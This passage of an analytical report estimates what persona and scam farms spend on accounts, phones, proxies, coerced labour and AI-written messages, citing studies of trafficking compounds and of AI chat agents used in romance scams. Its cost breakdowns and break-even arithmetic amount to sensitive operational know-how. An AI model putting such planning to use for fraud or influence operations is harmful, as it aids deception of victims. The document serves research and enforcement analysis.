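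At the top of the market, buyers pay for an audience. In *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024) collected 38,253 listings from 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $157. The listings totalled more than $64 million, or nearly $1,700 each, so a minority of very expensive accounts pulled the average up. The example farm's 6,000 accounts would cost $942,000 at the median price but about €500 at the bulk Facebook price, so an analyst has to check what the accounts had on them before choosing a price.

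The premium for an account's age alone is hard to isolate. In about 2019, Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that a month-old account on the Chinese app WeChat sold for around 55 yuan and a two-year-old one for around 230 yuan. The older account was also registered under a real name, so the 175-yuan difference reflects both age and registration.

Farms that want to advertise need accounts set up for it. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought such accounts for Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube. These cost considerably more than ordinary accounts, especially on YouTube, but were still inexpensive.

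### Phones, connections and pictures

Elizen and colleagues bought a phone-farm kit and took it apart. It was essentially a large USB hub that housed and powered 20 phones, each a bare circuit board without a screen or case. Suppliers salvage such boards from broken phones or buy factory rejects. Operators who don't want hardware can rent cloud phones, Android phones that exist only as software on a provider's servers.

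| Input | Buying equipment | Renting |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | $1,000 once for 20 boards | $1,200 a month for 25 cloud phones |
| Residential proxies | $50 a month for 20 addresses | $80 a month for 25 addresses |
| Opening accounts | $100 a month, by hand with bought SIM cards | $50 a month per phone number, or $20 per aged account |

A board costs $50 to buy and a cloud phone costs $48 a month to rent, so a board pays for itself in just over a month, before electricity, space and repairs. Renting makes sense for an operator who is starting out or expects to shut down soon. At $50 per board, Prince Group's 1,250 phones would have cost $62,500, or 82 cents for each of the 76,000 accounts the phones controlled.

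*Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) repeats HUMAN's figure of $2,790 a month for running a rented farm. The items in HUMAN's table add up to $2,970, so somebody probably swapped two digits. More importantly, the total includes only one $50 phone number. If each of the 25 phones needed its own, the monthly cost would be $4,170. HUMAN also has a commercial interest in showing that farms are cheap and easy to start. The individual prices are more useful than the total. More than half of the total goes on AI, messaging services and people to chat with victims.

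Residential proxies cost between $2.50 and $3.20 per address each month in HUMAN's table. They can be this cheap because the household whose connection carries the traffic may be unpaid and unaware of it. Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026) describes a paid proxy service covering 102 countries, whose operators allegedly used malware to access people's connections. *Read This Before You Buy That TV Streaming Stick* reports that the security company Bitsight found cheap television sticks that relayed proxy traffic at some times and were used for advertising fraud at others. Whoever controls such a stick earns money from both uses, so proxy customers don't have to cover its full cost.

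Pictures add little to the budget. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 would generate thousands of images, at half a cent or less each, or hundreds of videos. The model they used kept the same invented face across platforms.

An image of an identity document has to pass a check, so the price of generating one is a poor guide to the price of a usable document. As with verification codes, the cost depends on how often the first attempt fails. Digital forgeries have been traded for some years. *Analysing the digital transformation of the market for fake documents* counted 772 advertisements for them on one dark-web market in 2020 and 2021, compared with 331 for physical forgeries.

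### Renting a farm, or only its output

Some businesses rent out a whole farm. 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media*, from October 2025, describes Doublespeed, a startup funded by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Clients get control of thousands of accounts on physical phones. AI makes the content, and a person does the last 5 per cent of the work as a "touch up". According to a blog summary of the article, the service costs $1,500 to $7,500 a month, and Doublespeed claims not to support political efforts.

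A hacker later got into Doublespeed's systems and took control of its phones, about 1,100 in all. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* reported that the company ran at least hundreds of AI-generated accounts, which promoted products, often without the required disclosure. If the total was in the hundreds, Doublespeed had less than one account per phone, compared with about 61 at Prince Group. Some phones may have been idle, but an invented influencer with a following can also justify a dedicated phone, unlike a near-empty account. According to Futurism's *Phone Phreaks*, the hacker could see which TikTok accounts belonged to which phones, and a record of this would show the actual number of accounts per phone.

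A profitable service's fee can serve as a ceiling on what it spends per client, but a young company spending investors' money may not be profitable. Still, HUMAN's rented farm of 25 phones costs $2,970 a month, which is within Doublespeed's price range.

Customers who want only likes, comments or views pay much less. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 would buy 156,000 fake views on X, or about 6 cents per thousand. They also spent €130 on advertisements run from purchased accounts. The platforms showed these advertisements to users 206,234 times, at a cost of 63 cents per thousand views. Views from the platforms' own audiences were still cheap, but cost about ten times as much as fake views on X. Another €121 bought 17,442 fake comments on the same advertisements, at under a cent each.

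The sellers look like small businesses. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced payments for the NATO study and found that a wallet belonging to one apparently Russian provider had received about $265,000 over 26 months, in 681 payments averaging $390. A British-labelled provider received about $124,000 in 1,307 payments. Both totals are minimums, because a provider can use many wallets, and investigators could reliably trace only four of the study's ten payments.

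### Why account life matters more than price

A 20-cent account that lasts two days costs $3 a month, because the farm needs 15 of them to keep one account live. That is 18 times the monthly cost of a $2 account that lasts a year, which works out at 17 cents. The longer-lasting account also keeps its followers and conversations, whereas an operator using 20-cent accounts has to start again every two days and so can't sustain a month-long romance scam.

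The NATO study makes it possible to estimate account life on each platform. Five weeks after buying engagement, the researchers checked how many of the accounts that delivered it were gone. If a platform removes the same fraction of the surviving accounts every day, their average remaining life is 35 days divided by −ln(*s*), where *s* is the share still open after five weeks and ln is the natural logarithm. On X, 18 per cent survived, which gives 35 ÷ 1.71, or about 20 days. The last column of the table is the purchase price multiplied by 30 and divided by the average life.

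| Platform | Price (euro cents) | Removed within five weeks | Average remaining life | Cost per month (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 11 days | 197 |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 20 days | 1.9 |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 44 days | 4.6 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 44 days | 7.9 |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 71 days | 3.6 |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 141 days | 0.2 |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | Over two years | 0.3 |

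A TikTok account costs more than five times as much as an X account to buy, but much less per month of its estimated lifespan. The TikTok lifespan is extrapolated far beyond five weeks of data, so only the ranking deserves much trust. The accounts that delivered engagement may also differ from the kind sold at these prices, and some were probably old when the test began. Personas that chat with people could last longer or shorter than accounts that only give likes.

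The average removal rate across platforms also rose, from 13 per cent in 2024 to 50 per cent in 2025. By the same formula, and ignoring differences between platforms, the average life of an account fell from about 250 days to about 50. A farm maintaining the same number of accounts at an unchanged price would have spent five times as much on them each month.

How long an account lasts matters less to a business selling likes, because a like can remain after the account is removed. VKontakte removed 96 per cent of the accounts within five weeks, but 70 per cent of the fake engagement there was still up after four weeks.

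Buyers who pay $20 for an aged account must be paying for its history, which lets them start work immediately instead of spending weeks making a new account look established. Longer life doesn't explain the price, because the same $20 would buy 200 verification codes at 10 cents each. If each resulting account lasted 30 days, using them one after another would keep an account live for more than 16 years.

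Devices can cost more than accounts, depending on how many accounts share each device. A cloud phone and a proxy address together cost about $51 a month, which is far more than most accounts cost to replace if the phone runs only one. Running 61 accounts on the same phone lowers the monthly cost to 84 cents per account.

The farm with 400 phones would pay about $2,400 a month, or 40 cents per live account. This assumes that it owns its boards and uses them for two years, has one proxy address per phone, and opens its accounts with 10-cent codes that work the first time. The boards cost $20,000, or about $830 a month. The addresses cost $1,000 a month, and the 6,000 new codes cost $600. If the farm rented cloud phones instead, it would pay about $21,000 a month.

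Suppose the platform removes accounts faster and their life falls from 30 days to 15. To keep 6,000 accounts live, the farm has to open 400 a day, and its bill for codes rises by $600. That is a small sum for a business with 60 workers, but the workers also have to set up the accounts. If each one takes ten minutes, the farm needs about eight people working eight-hour days just to replace lost accounts, up from about four.

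## Counting the labour

Replacing lost accounts would occupy four to eight of the example farm's 60 workers. Most of the others would write posts or talk to people. Their labour is harder to price than phones or accounts because nobody publishes prices for it, and employers in much of the fraud business don't let workers leave.

### Who works in a persona farm

| Job | Work | What determines the number needed |
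|---|---|---|
| Account keepers | Open accounts and replace lost ones | Accounts lost per day |
| Writers and chatters | Write posts or hold conversations | Posts or live conversations |
| Translators | Turn messages into the audience's language | Languages the writers don't know |
| Technicians | Run phones, connections and software | Devices |
| Supervisors | Set quotas and check work | Staff |
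| Recruiters | Find workers, or buy them | Staff turnover |
| Cash handlers | Receive victims' money and move it on | Payments |

Small farms combine several of these jobs, while large fraud farms divide them further. Date Bait had separate teams for reception and supervision, and the South China Morning Post's *Suspected Filipino scammer reveals how Cambodian ring conned Singaporeans* (2026) concerns a woman accused of taking part in a three-level impersonation scam. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that worked with the Associated Press (AP), examined software that lets scammers track targets and pass them between workers. One victim may therefore deal with several workers, so adding up each worker's victims would count some people more than once.

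A headcount of the site leaves out some of the labour. A Ghanaian scammer who calls himself Voodu told CBS News that he hires online porn actors when a victim insists on a video call. Recruiters may live in the workers' home towns. Workers hired for other jobs can also end up handling cash, because some compounds make their workers open bank accounts or hand over the details of existing ones.

### Accounts per operator

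The number of accounts per worker depends on which workers are counted. The example farm has 6,000 live accounts and 60 workers, or 100 accounts each. But if 20 of the 60 are account keepers, technicians, supervisors and other support staff, the remaining 40 run 150 accounts each. If those 40 work in two equal shifts that share the same accounts, each worker on duty runs 300. All three figures are correct, so an analyst comparing farms has to check that the figures were calculated the same way.

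The example farm's output of 80,000 posts a day provides a check on its headcount. Cyber Front Z, a Russian influence operation, expected 200 comments per shift from each employee. At that rate, the farm's 40 writers would produce 8,000 posts, a tenth of the total, so software must be copying or writing most of the rest.

The best record of one person's workload in conversations comes from Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers sent to a scam compound in Myanmar. He smuggled out records and gave them to the AP, whose investigation the Altoona Mirror published as *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026). Koorimannil posed as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean woman, and had four days to make each target fall in love. He used software built on American AI models. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people across dozens of profiles, and in one month he targeted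 some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries.

He can't have had a real conversation with each of them. Fifty thousand a month is about 1,700 new people a day, or one every 35 seconds of a 16-hour shift. If he had 100 conversations going at once and each lasted the full four days, he would start about 25 a day, or 750 a month, which is 1.5 per cent of his targets. The others probably received only an opening message or an automatic reply. Taking 50,000 as the number of relationships one worker can manage would overstate it by a factor of more than 60.

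Seized equipment can also help estimate the number of workers. Myanmar's army stormed the Shunda compound in November 2025, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that more than 8,000 phones and 1,500 computers were seized. If each chatter had one computer, about 1,500 people could work at a time, with about five phones each. If each also ran three dozen profiles, there would be about seven accounts per phone, compared with 61 at Prince Group's facilities. Some of the phones may have been the workers' own, which would slightly raise the number of accounts per work phone. The example farm's 30 to 90 accounts per phone would suit racks of software-controlled phones but is probably far too high for a room full of chatters.

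### Pay and quotas in influence work

Published wage figures for influence work are rare, and most come from Russia. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, collected them from press reports and converted them into 2022 dollars. In 2014 and 2015 the Internet Research Agency advertised for "social media specialists" and "content managers" at 40,000 roubles a month, which Musser converts to between $2.86 and $9.53 an hour. The range is wide because the rouble collapsed in late 2014 and Musser allowed for anything from 160 to 240 hours of work a month.

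Cyber Front Z, which appears to have links to the agency, paid less. In 2022 it offered a job to a reporter from the St Petersburg publication *Fontanka* at a salary worth $1.41 to $2.78 an hour.

| Employer | Pay per hour | Expected output per hour | Labour cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency, 2014–15 | $2.86–9.53 | 5–6.25 tweets | $0.57–1.52 |
| Cyber Front Z, 2022 | $1.41–2.78 | 20–25 comments | $0.07–0.11 |

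The last column divides each employer's pay by its own quota, so pay for long hours is set against the output expected from long hours. Musser instead drew pay and speed independently, each from its full range, and got an average of 44 cents per post. That average falls between the figures for the two employers and fits neither. A better estimate is about 10 cents per post for a farm that comments under other people's posts, and about a dollar for one that maintains whole accounts by hand.

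Both figures assume that staff met their quotas and that the employer paid them by the month for this work alone. Musser notes that 44 cents is close to the 50 cents a post that Chinese propagandists supposedly earn, but cites research suggesting that most of them are salaried officials. Their posts may add nothing to the wage bill, although writing them takes time from other duties.

Records from 2025 and 2026 are more useful for quotas and headcounts than for pay. They include a count of 300 operators in one Chinese province. In the Argentine campaign, the target was 20 posts a day from each account, so an employee writing 200 posts a shift could supply ten accounts.

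At Cyber Front Z's rates, the example farm's 60 workers would cost between $20,000 and $27,000 a month. That is roughly ten times the $2,400 it spends on phones, connections and accounts, before adjusting for wage growth since 2022.

### How many people work in scam compounds

The usual figure for the scam workforce is 300,000, but UN bodies differ on whether it is a minimum or a maximum and on which countries it covers. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites estimates of at least 300,000 people from 66 countries. UN News (2026) applies the number to Southeast Asia. The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN's migration agency, gave a figure of up to 300,000 for Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos.

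The agencies also differ on how many of these workers are victims. The IOM put the number of trafficked people in the tens of thousands. OHCHR believes that employers deceived most of the workforce about the job or the conditions, and it treats people deceived or coerced into scamming as trafficked even if they agreed to come. By that definition, more than 150,000 of 300,000 workers would be trafficked. The IOM may be using a narrower definition or counting only cases with stronger evidence.

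UNOG Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia* records that in 2023 OHCHR cited estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia might be working under coercion. The 36 per cent difference between their total of 220,000 and the later figure of 300,000 isn't a reliable measure of growth, because the earlier estimates cover people under coercion in two countries and the later one covers all workers in a larger area.

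Estimates for a single site are easier to test. Wu (2026), in *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people*, describes a visit to the O'Smach complex, which covers about 80 hectares and so had about 125 workers per hectare. Survivors told OHCHR of compounds of over 500 acres (200 hectares), which would hold about 25,000 people at the same density. This agrees with OHCHR's finding that the largest sites have tens of thousands of workers. Satellite pictures can therefore support a rough headcount, although land area alone doesn't show how much of a site is built on or how tall the buildings are.

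### Quotas, fines and debts

Compounds set their quotas in money. A Bangladeshi survivor told OHCHR that he had to sign an 18-month contract to make $200,000 in profit, or about $11,000 a month. *Trafficked to Myanmar* (2025), by the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism, describes "Jaclyn", a former security guard whose team of ten had to bring in at least 20 million pesos a month (about $350,000, or $35,000 each). A Thai survivor described a target of $9,500 a day. For one person this would be $285,000 a month, but if the target applied to a team of ten, each member's share would be $28,500 a month, close to Jaclyn's.

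These numbers are poor evidence of how much workers bring in. Jaclyn's team missed its target, and managers made its members run laps in the midday sun and sometimes beat her with a pipe. Koorimannil says his employers also beat him for underperforming, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Story of Kerala Man Trafficked to AI-Integrated Scam Centre in Myanmar* (2026).

Employers may benefit from a quota that nobody can meet, because each failure justifies a fine. Most survivors OHCHR interviewed had received some wages, but none had received everything the employer promised. Missed quotas added to workers' "debts", and one report described compounds charging $50 for a single painkiller.

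The Cambodian network around Poipet that OpenAI disrupted in 2026 left similar records. Users made social media advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, accommodation, meals, visas and work permits. They also kept records of employees' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts, though OpenAI couldn't determine any individual's circumstances. The debts may be connected to the advertised benefits, since an employer who pays for a flight and a visa can charge the worker for them later.

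### What coerced labour costs the employer

An employer who withholds wages still has to pay for recruitment. Some compounds buy workers from others, including through online marketplaces. OHCHR doesn't give the prices, but two survivors had to settle "bills" of more than $3,000 and $4,500, supposedly for recruitment and living costs, before they could leave. These bills are best treated as a high estimate of recruitment costs, because the employer had reason to inflate them and some workers had already paid for their own travel. The Star's *Electro-shocks, beatings and torture* (2025) describes an Ethiopian whose father sold the family's farmland to buy his plane ticket.

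The monthly cost of recruitment depends on how long the worker stays. Over an 18-month contract, a recruitment cost of $3,000 to $4,500 comes to between $170 and $250 a month. The man interviewed in The China Story's *The Pig Butcher's Payroll* spent seven months in a Myanmar compound, over which the same cost comes to between $430 and $640 a month. By comparison, the entire monthly salary Cyber Front Z paid was worth about $340 to $440.

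Compounds recover some of this cost through long hours. Survivors told OHCHR they worked more than 16 hours a day, sometimes for months without a day off. At 480 hours a month, recruitment for a seven-month stay costs between 90 cents and $1.34 an hour. This is slightly below Cyber Front Z's hourly pay, but it excludes food, any wages, and the cost of confining workers.

Holding workers captive requires walls, dormitories and armed guards. Survivors reported that operations at the same site sold workers to each other, which suggests that several employers can share these costs. Employers also pay for official protection. Survivors saw police officers enter compounds and take money from managers, and some said managers hid or moved them before a raid. The bribes buy warning of the raid, but the staff can't work while they are hiding.

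Raids can also remove an entire workforce. About 7,000 people left compounds on the border between Thailand and Myanmar in just over two weeks in February 2025. Replacing all of them at $3,000 to $4,500 each would cost $21 million to $32 million. OHCHR cites observers who say compounds quickly find new recruits after such releases, so the employers evidently think the expense is worthwhile.

Captives also have little reason to work well. Himal Press' *Scam Factories* describes a couple, Ben and Moira, who arrived in Cambodia expecting casino jobs and at first refused to make calls. Employers respond with more supervision. The AP describes supervisors walking among the desks with electric batons, and CloudSeven, one of the products C4ADS examined, uses more than 20 AI models to report on employees' behaviour.

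Ransoms offset some of these costs. Ben and Moira's captors wanted $20,000, and OHCHR heard of demands for $30,000 and $100,000. A $30,000 ransom pays for recruiting seven to ten replacements. A captive who scams badly can therefore still make money for the compound, which helps explain why employers put up with poor work.

The quotas suggest another reason employers use coercion. A worker who brings in a tenth of the Bangladeshi contract's target earns the employer about $1,100 a month, which probably covers the cost of recruiting and feeding him. Coercion also stops workers from quitting with their list of victims. An employer who relied on willing workers would have to pay them enough to offset the risk of prison, and might still lose the best ones to rivals.

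### Teams that pay their staff

Voodu runs a small "boiler room" team in Ghana that sends victims chocolates and teddy bears and messages them constantly. He can hire a performer for a single call, whereas compounds keep performers on site. A CNN investigation carried by ABC 17 News found that traffickers increasingly target women for their faces and voices.

A team like Voodu's doesn't need guards or dormitories, and can shrink when business is poor. But the organiser has to pay people enough to stay, probably including a share of the money victims send. A paid team's labour costs are therefore likely to rise and fall with its revenue, while a compound has to house and guard its workers even in a bad month.

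Geography is only a rough guide to which model a farm uses. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, reported that police in Namibia dismantled a centre in 2024 where 88 young people were forced to conduct scams. Scam operations have also spread to South Asia, according to OHCHR, but the survivors it interviewed from India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had worked in compounds abroad, so their experience doesn't show what paid scam labour costs in those countries. Local pay for English-speaking office work, with an allowance for legal risk, would be a better starting point.

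### Whether AI will shrink the workforce

Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, told the AP that in the world now taking shape, "maybe you don't need human scammers anymore", because AI agents could work around the clock. The opposing prediction is that AI will make each conversation cheaper, so farms will hold many more and still need plenty of staff. If software doubles the number of conversations each worker can manage, a farm needs fewer workers only if it wants less than double its current number of conversations.

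Cheaper conversations give fraud farms good reason to pursue more people, including those with less money or in smaller language groups. Koorimannil's targets included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a widowed tailor in Kurdistan, whom a Malayalam speaker could hardly have courted without translation software. One tool that C4ADS studied covers more than 100 languages.

The UN's drugs and crime office estimated that cyberscam victims in the Asia-Pacific lost up to $114 billion in 2025, at least triple the 2023 figure (*Asia-Pacific cyberscam victims lost up to US$114 billion last year*, South China Morning Post, 2026). Even if the workforce had doubled, losses per worker would have risen by at least half. AI may be responsible, but scammers may also have found richer victims, or officials may have become better at counting losses.

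Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows no sign that the workforce is shrinking. The IOM reported a dramatic increase in the number of people forced into scam work. Its director general, Amy Pope, said gangs were recruiting people who often spoke very good English and had degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns of Growing Trafficking Pipeline to Online Scam Centers* (2026). The Poipet network was advertising for chatters while using ChatGPT to write and translate messages. Satellite images show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown along the Thai border in autumn 2025.

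Recruitment doesn't prove growth, however, because farms also hire to replace people who have left. The crackdown may also have caused some of the hiring and building. But an owner who expected chatbots to replace the workers in a new compound within a year or two would have little reason to build it, unless it could pay for itself quickly.

The mix of jobs is probably changing faster than the total number of workers. Software already does much of the translation and some of the first contact and supervision, while farms still recruit people for video calls and use people to take victims' money. Payroll records by job would show this more clearly than a headcount. If AI is replacing staff, the number of people handling first contact should fall before the number handling payments.

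Influence farms have less reason to expand, since an extra post brings in no money unless the sponsor pays for it. If the sponsor's budget and targets stay the same, a manager whose writers become five times as productive can lay off most of them. But a manager whom the sponsor judges by the number of posts may prefer to keep the writers and report five times as many posts.

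## Working out what AI saves

A manager can lay off most of the writers only if software makes the rest several times as productive. Whether it does depends on what the writers' time costs, how quickly they can check a machine's drafts, and how many drafts they discard. Musser, who collected the Russian wage figures, combined these quantities in a cost model in 2023. The model covers only the cost of producing text, not the cost of accounts, phones or managers.

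### The cost of a post

A worker who earns *w* an hour and writes *L* posts an hour costs the farm *w*/*L* per post. In a human-machine team, the worker prompts a language model and checks its drafts instead, and gets through α times as many. Each draft costs *w*/(α × *L*) in labour, plus a small amount, *IC*, for running the model. If only a share *p* of the drafts is good enough to use, the farm needs 1/*p* drafts for every post, so a post costs:

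(*w*/(α × *L*) + *IC*) / *p*

| Symbol | Meaning | Musser's range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | Hourly wage | $1.41–9.53 | $5.47 |
| *L* | Posts written by hand per hour | 5–25 | 15 |
| α | Drafts generated and checked in the time it takes to write one post | 2–10 | 6 |
| *IC* | Inference cost, the price of running the model for one draft | $0.0006–0.024 | About $0.01 |
| *p* | Share of drafts that are usable, if necessary after a light edit | Left open | 0.75 in the example below |

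At the midpoints, a handwritten post costs $5.47 ÷ 15, or about 36 cents. An AI draft costs 6.1 cents in labour and 1 cent for the model. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, each usable post costs 7.1 ÷ 0.75, or about 9 cents, which is 74 per cent less.

A bad enough model would cost more than it saved, because staff would spend their time rejecting drafts. The two methods cost the same when *p* equals 1/α + *IC* × *L*/*w*. In the midpoint case that is 0.167 + 0.027, or about 0.19, so the model saves money if one draft in five is usable.

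Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges instead of using midpoints. The average break-even point was about 25 per cent. The average saving was over 67 per cent when three-quarters of drafts were usable, and Musser estimates that a highly reliable model could save at most about 70 per cent. The simulation is less favourable than the midpoint case because unfavourable combinations worsen the result more than favourable ones improve it. When α ranges from 2 to 10, the average of 1/α is 0.20, compared with one-sixth at the midpoint, and the model's price matters much more in draws with very low wages.

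Musser estimated that a propagandist could save more than $3 million over ten million posts. Some campaigns have been that large. Musser estimated from the size of the files Twitter released that two groups of accounts, one linked to Serbia and the other to Saudi Arabia, had each posted about 17 million tweets by December 2021. But many of the Saudi posts were automated quotations from the Quran, so there was no writing work for a language model to save.

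### Updating the prices

This calculation uses model prices from 2023, which are now out of date. OpenAI then charged $0.00006 per token (a word or part of a word) for GPT-4, its most powerful model at the time, and its competitor Cohere charged a quarter of that. Musser assumed 40 tokens per post, so a post would cost 0.24 cents at OpenAI's price and 0.06 cents at Cohere's. The top of the range, 2.4 cents, allows for farms that run a model less efficiently on their own machines.

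Redoing the case for 2026 doesn't require an exact model price, because labour made up 86 per cent of the cost of a draft even when the model cost 1 cent. A free model would lower the midpoint cost only from 9.4 to 8.1 cents per post, and the break-even point from 0.19 to 0.17, so any price below 1 cent would give a result within those ranges.

A draft can also cost more than it did in Musser's example. Some farms now send the model a persona's history and pages of standing instructions with every request, and AI companies charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. At 5 cents a draft, a post would cost about 15 cents. Writing by hand would become cheaper only if the price reached 21 cents a draft, nearly 90 times the cost of generating a short post with GPT-4 in 2023.

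Lower model prices matter most to farms with the lowest labor costs. The table compares quick comments (about 10 cents each by hand), the midpoint case (36 cents) and posts from fully maintained accounts (about $1).

| Cost by hand | With a model at 1 cent a draft | With a free model | Break-even share at 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 3.6 cents | 2.2 cents | 0.27 |
| 36 cents | 9.4 cents | 8.1 cents | 0.19 |
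| $1 | 23.6 cents | 22.2 cents | 0.18 |

Better writing from the models has probably changed the result more than price cuts have. Even with a free model and no rejected drafts, the midpoint cost is 6.1 cents, all of it for the checker's time. To reduce that cost, the farm has to check faster or stop checking. Musser thought most campaigns would keep a human reviewer, except where the aim was only to distract people and the quality of each post didn't matter.

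### How much faster do people get?

The speed-up is the weakest number in the model. The figure that matters to the farm is α × *p*, the number of finished posts a worker produces with AI for each one produced without it. At the midpoints, this is 4.5.

Musser cites studies of ordinary workplaces that found much smaller gains. Call-centre staff were 14 per cent more productive with a language model, and college-educated professionals finished various tasks in 37 per cent less time, or about 1.6 times as fast. The range for α is based roughly on studies of programmers. In one, α was about 4.3, but the programmers accepted only a quarter of the suggestions, so their output rose by 6 per cent. The studies are from 2023 or earlier, and a slogan is easier to write than a computer program. Still, a scam chatter's job is closer to a call-centre worker's than to any other job studied.

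Whether AI is worth buying for the farm in the running example depends on this difference. Its 40 writers produce 8,000 posts a day at Cyber Front Z's rate. If each became 4.5 times as productive, nine could do the work, which would save 31 salaries, or $10,500 to $13,600 a month. The drafts would cost about $3,200 a month at 1 cent each, or $770 at GPT-4's price in 2023. If the writers improved only as much as the call-centre staff did, the farm would save about five salaries, which wouldn't cover the $3,200 for drafts.

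An analyst with access to a farm's records can skip α and *p* and compare posts per worker before and after the farm adopted the software. The same arithmetic shows whether the workers could be checking every post. Forty people working 4.5 times as fast could approve 36,000 posts a day. The example farm publishes 80,000, so at least 44,000 must be copies or drafts that nobody checked.

### From posts to conversations

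Savings on posts may not carry over to fraud, because a single bad message can end a romance scam that took weeks to build, whereas a post can fail without harming the next one.

The best evidence on what AI saves comes from Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders from romance-investment scams in Southeast Asia, along with five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 were more senior, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

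Insiders described a division of about 300 people in Myanmar in which 87 per cent of the staff made first contact with victims or built up their trust. That would be about 260 people doing scripted text chat, work a language model might take over. The paper also applies the 87 per cent figure to scam labour in general, but it comes from one division, and a compound that specialises in fake police calls could divide its staff quite differently.

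From late 2024, the researchers asked about AI in detail. All 34 insiders they interviewed in this period used ChatGPT every day to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. A minority described trials of one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. None reported a scam in which software handled the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying an AI company for each message.

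That is plausible for the models of the time. A captive who sends one message a minute for 16 hours a day sends 28,800 a month. Recruitment costs of $170 to $640 a month come to between 0.6 and 2.2 cents per message, excluding food and guards. At GPT-4's 2023 price, 2.2 cents bought about 370 tokens of output. The reply would be much shorter, but the model also has to process the persona's story and weeks of conversation to generate it, so falling prices matter far more for chat than for posts.

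### Can a chatbot win people's trust?

Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each. They told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a software agent, built mainly on Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a persona, a memory of earlier days and a casual texting style. Thirty-two people enrolled and 22 finished.

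The volunteers trusted the software more overall. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007). The software also scored higher on emotional trust and connection, but the results for reliability and online trust were inconclusive.

On the last day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers, ten (46 per cent) agreed when the software asked and four (18 per cent) when the human partners did. The paper doesn't report how many agreed to both requests, and the strength of the result depends on that number. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time if all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the software's, and about 18 per cent of the time if none of them did. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity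 tool, and some volunteers may have had more use for the productivity tool.

The volunteers sent the software 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. It may have earned more trust because it was available and attentive for more of the day, while the human partners took part as one of their work duties. Even if so, the result is still relevant to a farm's owner, because constant attention is what makes human chatters expensive.

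The comparison with real scam workers is less certain. As the researchers point out, the human partners lacked the months of practice that compound workers get. The volunteers came mainly from a university community and had agreed to keep talking, whereas most targets of a scam never reply. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than sending someone your savings. The experiment is good evidence that a model from early 2025 could keep a friendly conversation going for a week without most people catching on, but it doesn't show how many victims a chatbot would bring in.

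### Chat tools for scammers

A small team doesn't have to build such an agent, because others sell access to one. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a Telegram bot marketed for romance scams, with more than 10,000 monthly users. Users could choose between several AI models, including Claude, which the bot's makers advertised as the "high EQ model" for its emotional intelligence. The bot also produced images and supported users targeting people in the United States, Japan and Korea.

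Some of the ten thousand users may have tried the bot only once, and one user could run many personas, so the figure isn't a count of scammers or personas. Spreading development over that many customers does lower the cost of tools for small operators. If development costs $20,000, a compound building the bot for 100 chatters spends $200 on each, while a seller with 10,000 customers needs to recover only $2 from each. The scammer still has to read and send each suggestion, so this is a human-machine team, and the saving has the same limits as with posts.

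Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that had gone much further by April 2026, with more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented people, in conversations with at least 25,000 users. Writing that many messages would have taken about 176 people, each sending one a minute for 16 hours a day.

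The studio could automate so much because users paid for messages with coins bought in the app. It earned money from the conversation itself, at up to 94 messages per user in a fortnight, and didn't need skilled staff to talk anyone into a fake investment. Its ratio of software to staff may therefore not apply to a romance-investment scam.

The studio also paid human workers for each message, video call and social media follow. About a quarter of the profiles that users saw belonged to these workers, who made the apps look authentic by doing what Claude couldn't. A second, cheaper model suggested replies for them to tap, so their profiles also relied partly on AI text.

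The price the studio paid per message isn't public. It bought access to Claude through Chinese resellers, which often use stolen cards and login keys, so it may have paid less than the official price. For the same reason, an AI company's price list gives only an upper estimate of what a criminal pays for AI.

### Software that runs the accounts

Writing is only part of the work in an influence farm. Somebody also has to decide which persona should answer which post and keep track of what each persona has said. At the Internet Research Agency, managers and specialists did this.

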